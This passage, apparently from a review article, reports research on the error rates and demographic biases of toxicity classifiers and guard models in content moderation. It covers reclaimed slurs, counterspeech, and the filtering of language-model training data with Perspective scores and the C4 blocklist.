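### Models built for moderation

Several companies and institutes have trained language models specifically to moderate, and these are known as guard models. Hu ran four of them on the same items, leaving out the moral judgements:

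| Guard model | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The six general models averaged 32.9% false alarms on these items, or about 23% without Llama-3.1-8B. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard raise few false alarms largely because they flag so little. WildGuard has the best balance, but its training data, like Aegis's, overlaps with one of the test sets.

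WildGuard looks far worse on reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 social media posts containing a slur for black people, gay people or women. For each post, at least five members of the community concerned had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not standalone posts, but a platform that used it to remove posts would have taken down all of these reclaimed uses.

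The other systems did better, but still not well. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about that often. Only two systems, both from OpenAI, beat that, and only after the researchers had added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. Agreement with the communities was lowest for the slur against black people, where kappa was near or below zero for almost every system.

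The definitions improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when a line was added to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Chance and Chang attribute this to a uniform drop in the scores, which would not help the model tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The drop was not quite uniform, at 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model may have become slightly better at telling them apart. It also became more likely to miss derogatory uses.

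Some of these errors are hard to avoid. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, but a moderation system that sees only the text often cannot tell whether the author does.

### Repeating a hateful claim to reject it

People who argue against hate speech often have to repeat it. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that the claim that Jews are greedy goes back to medieval stereotypes is mentioning the claim, not making it. A classifier that reacts only to the words will flag both the hateful claim and the reply to it.

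Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using hateful statements paired with experts' replies countering them.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective (identity attack) | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
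| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The language models did better on both counts, though the numbers are small. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 flagged eight of 90 replies. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether each reply used or mentioned the hateful words, it wrongly answered "used" for 20% of them. Across the hate speech test and a parallel one on misinformation, it flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it got this question wrong and 4.5% of the others. Misreading a mention as a use therefore seems to be part of the problem, although some replies may be harder to read in every respect.

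Error rates also depended on whom the reply defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies about Jews, 9.1% about people of colour and 4.8% about Muslims, but only 1.2% about women and 0.8% about migrants. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that the models treat the mere mention of some groups as unacceptable. The results don't establish this, because the replies differ in more than the group's name. For example, someone rebutting an antisemitic conspiracy theory may have to repeat uglier claims than someone rebutting a complaint about migrants. Swapping the names, as the 2024 audit did, would separate the two explanations.

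The remedy was a longer prompt that defined the distinction, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step before answering. With this prompt, GPT-4's false positive rate on the replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and it still caught 77.6% of the hateful statements, down from 80.0%. The examples alone reduced the false positive rate to 5.0%, and the definition and instruction alone reduced it to 5.4%.

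This is a large improvement with little downside, and unlike the definitions of reclaimed slurs, it gives the model a distinction it can usually find in the text itself. It may be less effective on a platform because experts wrote the replies, and their rejections are probably clearer than those of ordinary users. People who learn that the system tolerates mentions can also present their own hatred as a quotation, a risk that Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge.

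### Newer language models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and most of the open models in *Safety-Flag* date from 2024. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested much newer models, which rarely flagged harmless statements just for naming a group.

The group named in a statement still affected whether some of these models recognised it as hateful. Wang and Song measured the share of hateful templates for which a model's verdict depended on which of seven groups was named. It was 10.5% for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. For example, Hy4 allowed a statement that letting more immigrants into government would ruin the country, treating it as legitimate political commentary.

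## Toxicity scores used to filter language models

Developers of language models also use toxicity classifiers to choose training text and to screen what a model writes. A wrongly flagged comment on a moderated site means the loss of one comment, but the same error in a language model's filter can change how the model treats a whole subject. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* using Perspective, which tended to overrate the toxicity of harmless text about gay people.

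### Training on filtered web pages

The researchers started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million web pages. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so it picks up insults if its training pages contain them. They scored the pages for toxicity with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained new models on the rest.

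The thresholds were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers recommend for moderating comments. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the pages, although only 0.6% of C4 pages score 0.5 or more, so most of what it removed was probably harmless even by Perspective's estimate.

The researchers tested each model by having it continue 100,000 short openings taken from the web, 25 times per opening. They also measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

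| Pages removed | Pages kept | Non-toxic openings with at least one continuation scored above 0.5 | Loss on pages scored below 0.1 | Loss on pages scored 0.5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The strictest filter left the model about as good at predicting web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

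The researchers also filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations, and the researchers used the first that a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, they used the lowest-scoring one. Combined with the strictest training filter, this reduced the 44% to 1%. Human raters confirmed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text.

### Why most of the remaining flags are wrong

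Among the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives. The evidence is thin for the very strongest combination, which left only three to rate.

The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the standard model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. The figures for "muslim" were 3.9% and 11.7%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Even if those judgments are right, the share of false positives could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, depending on how many of the unclear cases are false positives.

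When a language model generates fewer toxic texts, a larger share of the texts that a toxicity classifier flags are harmless, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model generates 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are toxic, and that a classifier flags 80% of the toxic texts and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 800 toxic and 90 harmless texts, so 10% of the flags are wrong. If filtering cuts the toxic texts to 50 out of 10,000, the classifier flags 40 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so 71% of the flags are wrong. If 30 of the wrongly flagged texts contain the word "gay" in both cases, their share of all flagged texts rises from 3% to 21%.

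Filtering the training pages would presumably make a model write less about gay people. But the openings came from unfiltered web text, so they could still mention gay people.

Welbl and colleagues published seven other false positives, all high-scoring continuations from a model with both filters. Their subjects include beer, oysters and learning the double bass. Five contain a word like "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell a slur for Hispanic people, and those letters probably caused Perspective's high scores. A sixth describes a music app called Idiot B+.

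A developer who keeps lowering the toxicity score at this stage is mostly training the model to avoid harmless text. Welbl and colleagues warn that lowering it further might worsen the side effects without making the model less toxic in people's judgment.

### Text about and by minority groups

Training on filtered pages raised the loss on harmless text, and raised it more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the standard model's loss was almost the same for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for white-aligned tweets, although the standard model's loss was already higher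 on AAE tweets (5.53 against 4.77).

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with GPT-2 and other methods. One method, PPLM, adjusts a model's activations during writing to lower the text's score from a toxicity classifier. It multiplied perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". These are loss increases of about 0.74 and 1.46. The researchers had used Perspective to exclude toxic tweets, so the damage extends to text that a toxicity classifier accepts.

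Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between tweets in African American English (AAE) and their white-aligned equivalents. GeDi, another of the methods, combines GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of ordinary GPT-2. Every detoxified model went off topic more often when the tweet was in AAE.

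Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity data, in which identity terms and African American English (AAE) predict the toxic label. This explanation is very likely right, given how classifiers trained on such data behave, but they didn't repeat the experiment with a debiased classifier to confirm it.

A small rise in loss is no proof that a filter is fair. Suppose an output filter accepts any text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that, for a text of n tokens,

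increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε)/n

The filter lowers the probability of the whole text by a factor of at most 1/ε, and the loss averages the effect over all n tokens. If a filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about women, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 18.4/100, or 0.18 per token. The model would almost never write about women, but its loss would rise only about as much as it did on the least toxic pages with the strictest training filter.

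### Pages removed by a word list

Even the "standard" model was trained on filtered text. Its training data, C4, excludes every page containing a word, such as "sex" or "porn", from a blocklist originally written to filter a search engine's suggestions. A blocklist is the extreme case of a classifier that relies on single words, since one listed word is always enough to exclude a page.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the list had removed. They grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

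Of the identities the researchers checked, sexual orientations had the strongest association with removal. They read a sample of 50 removed pages that mention "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. The dialects were estimated using a program trained on tweets, so the categories are rough for web pages. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages are in AAE, but the removal rates imply that the share was only about 0.11% before filtering, so the blocklist is not the main reason the share is so low. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists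 on web text at all.

### Filters measured in 2025 and 2026

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on English web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The table shows six of the filters. The two quality filters keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have recommended.

| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
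| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality, compared with Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The harm filters removed text about women more often than text about men, but part of the difference probably reflects sexual content rather than gender itself. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was "pornographic actor". The quality filters removed far more text than any of the harm filters, and they removed text about men more often than text about women.

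*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The blocklist again stood out, flagging 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Dolma's classifier showed no such bias, flagging 20.5% and 23.0% respectively. Three guard models all flagged the transgender mentions more often. Llama Guard 3, for instance, flagged 38.1% of them and 21.5% of the cisgender ones.

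These rates don't show how much text about each group a filter removes overall, because every sentence in the comparison had already been flagged. Two students who annotated 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that 13 of 16 automated filters, including toxicity filters, were more likely to remove web pages written in African American English than pages written in white-aligned English.

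Some evidence also suggests that toxicity filters do less damage than one would expect. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences with queer slang. Slang terms with higher toxicity scores were not significantly harder for the model, but terms in sentences with low quality scores were. The paper suggests that quality filters may be keeping such slang out of the training data. Unusual sentences could also be both hard to predict and likely to get low quality scores, regardless of what the filter removed.

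None of these recent studies measures the share of harmless text about each group that a filter removes. Some count removals without checking whether the text was harmless, and others check a sample for harm without breaking down the results by group. Dodge's reading of 50 pages comes closest, but it covers only two words.

### Milder filters, better classifiers and keeping the text

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. Filtering with Perspective at 0.8 removed almost equal shares of mentions of women and men, though it removed very little text. In Welbl's experiment, a threshold of 0.2 hardly affected the loss on the least toxic pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that stricter filters made a model's writing less toxic but made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Removing the most toxic 2% of C4 left the model's question-answering performance almost unchanged,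 while removing 39% lowered it by 2.7% on average.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes removing the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. Because this share is fixed, at least four in five of the removed documents are harmless if only 1% of a language's documents are toxic.

People can only audit a sample of a corpus with hundreds of millions of pages. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), reviewers checked 975 documents that a deliberately cautious classifier had rated as severely harmful. They confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false positives were spam, safety data sheets and source code, so identity terms were not the main problem there. Errors do less harm in this project because the developers add a generated reflection to each flagged document instead of deleting it.

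Replacing the classifier helps only if the new one makes fewer of the errors that matter for the task. *SLAyiNG* compares four classifiers on 790 sentences with queer slang, half of them harmful. A version of HateBERT had the best F1 and caught 80% of the harmful sentences, but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. Dolma's classifier caught only 29% of the harmful sentences but wrongly flagged only about 6% of the harmless ones, so it may well be preferable for choosing training text.

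Some developers have avoided scoring individual pages for toxicity. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta did no additional filtering of the training data, partly because of the risk of "accidental demographic erasure". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing whole websites and domains that Meta considered harmful or that carried adult content.

Other methods score the text but keep it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) writes each passage's Perspective score into the training data, so that the model can later be told to write non-toxic text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) has a language model rewrite unsafe passages to explain their risks. These methods keep more of the subject matter than filtering does, but they don't remove the shortcut. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of a harmless passage about gay people, the first method teaches the model that the passage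 is toxic, and a rewriter that relied on a similar score could add a warning to the passage.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports the effects of adding toxic text from the forum 4chan to a model's training data. The model became more toxic, but it also represented toxicity more clearly, so steering its activations away from toxicity afterwards worked better. Up to a point, the steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. However, the paper defines toxicity by Perspective's scores, and a model that had stopped mentioning gay people would also get low scores.
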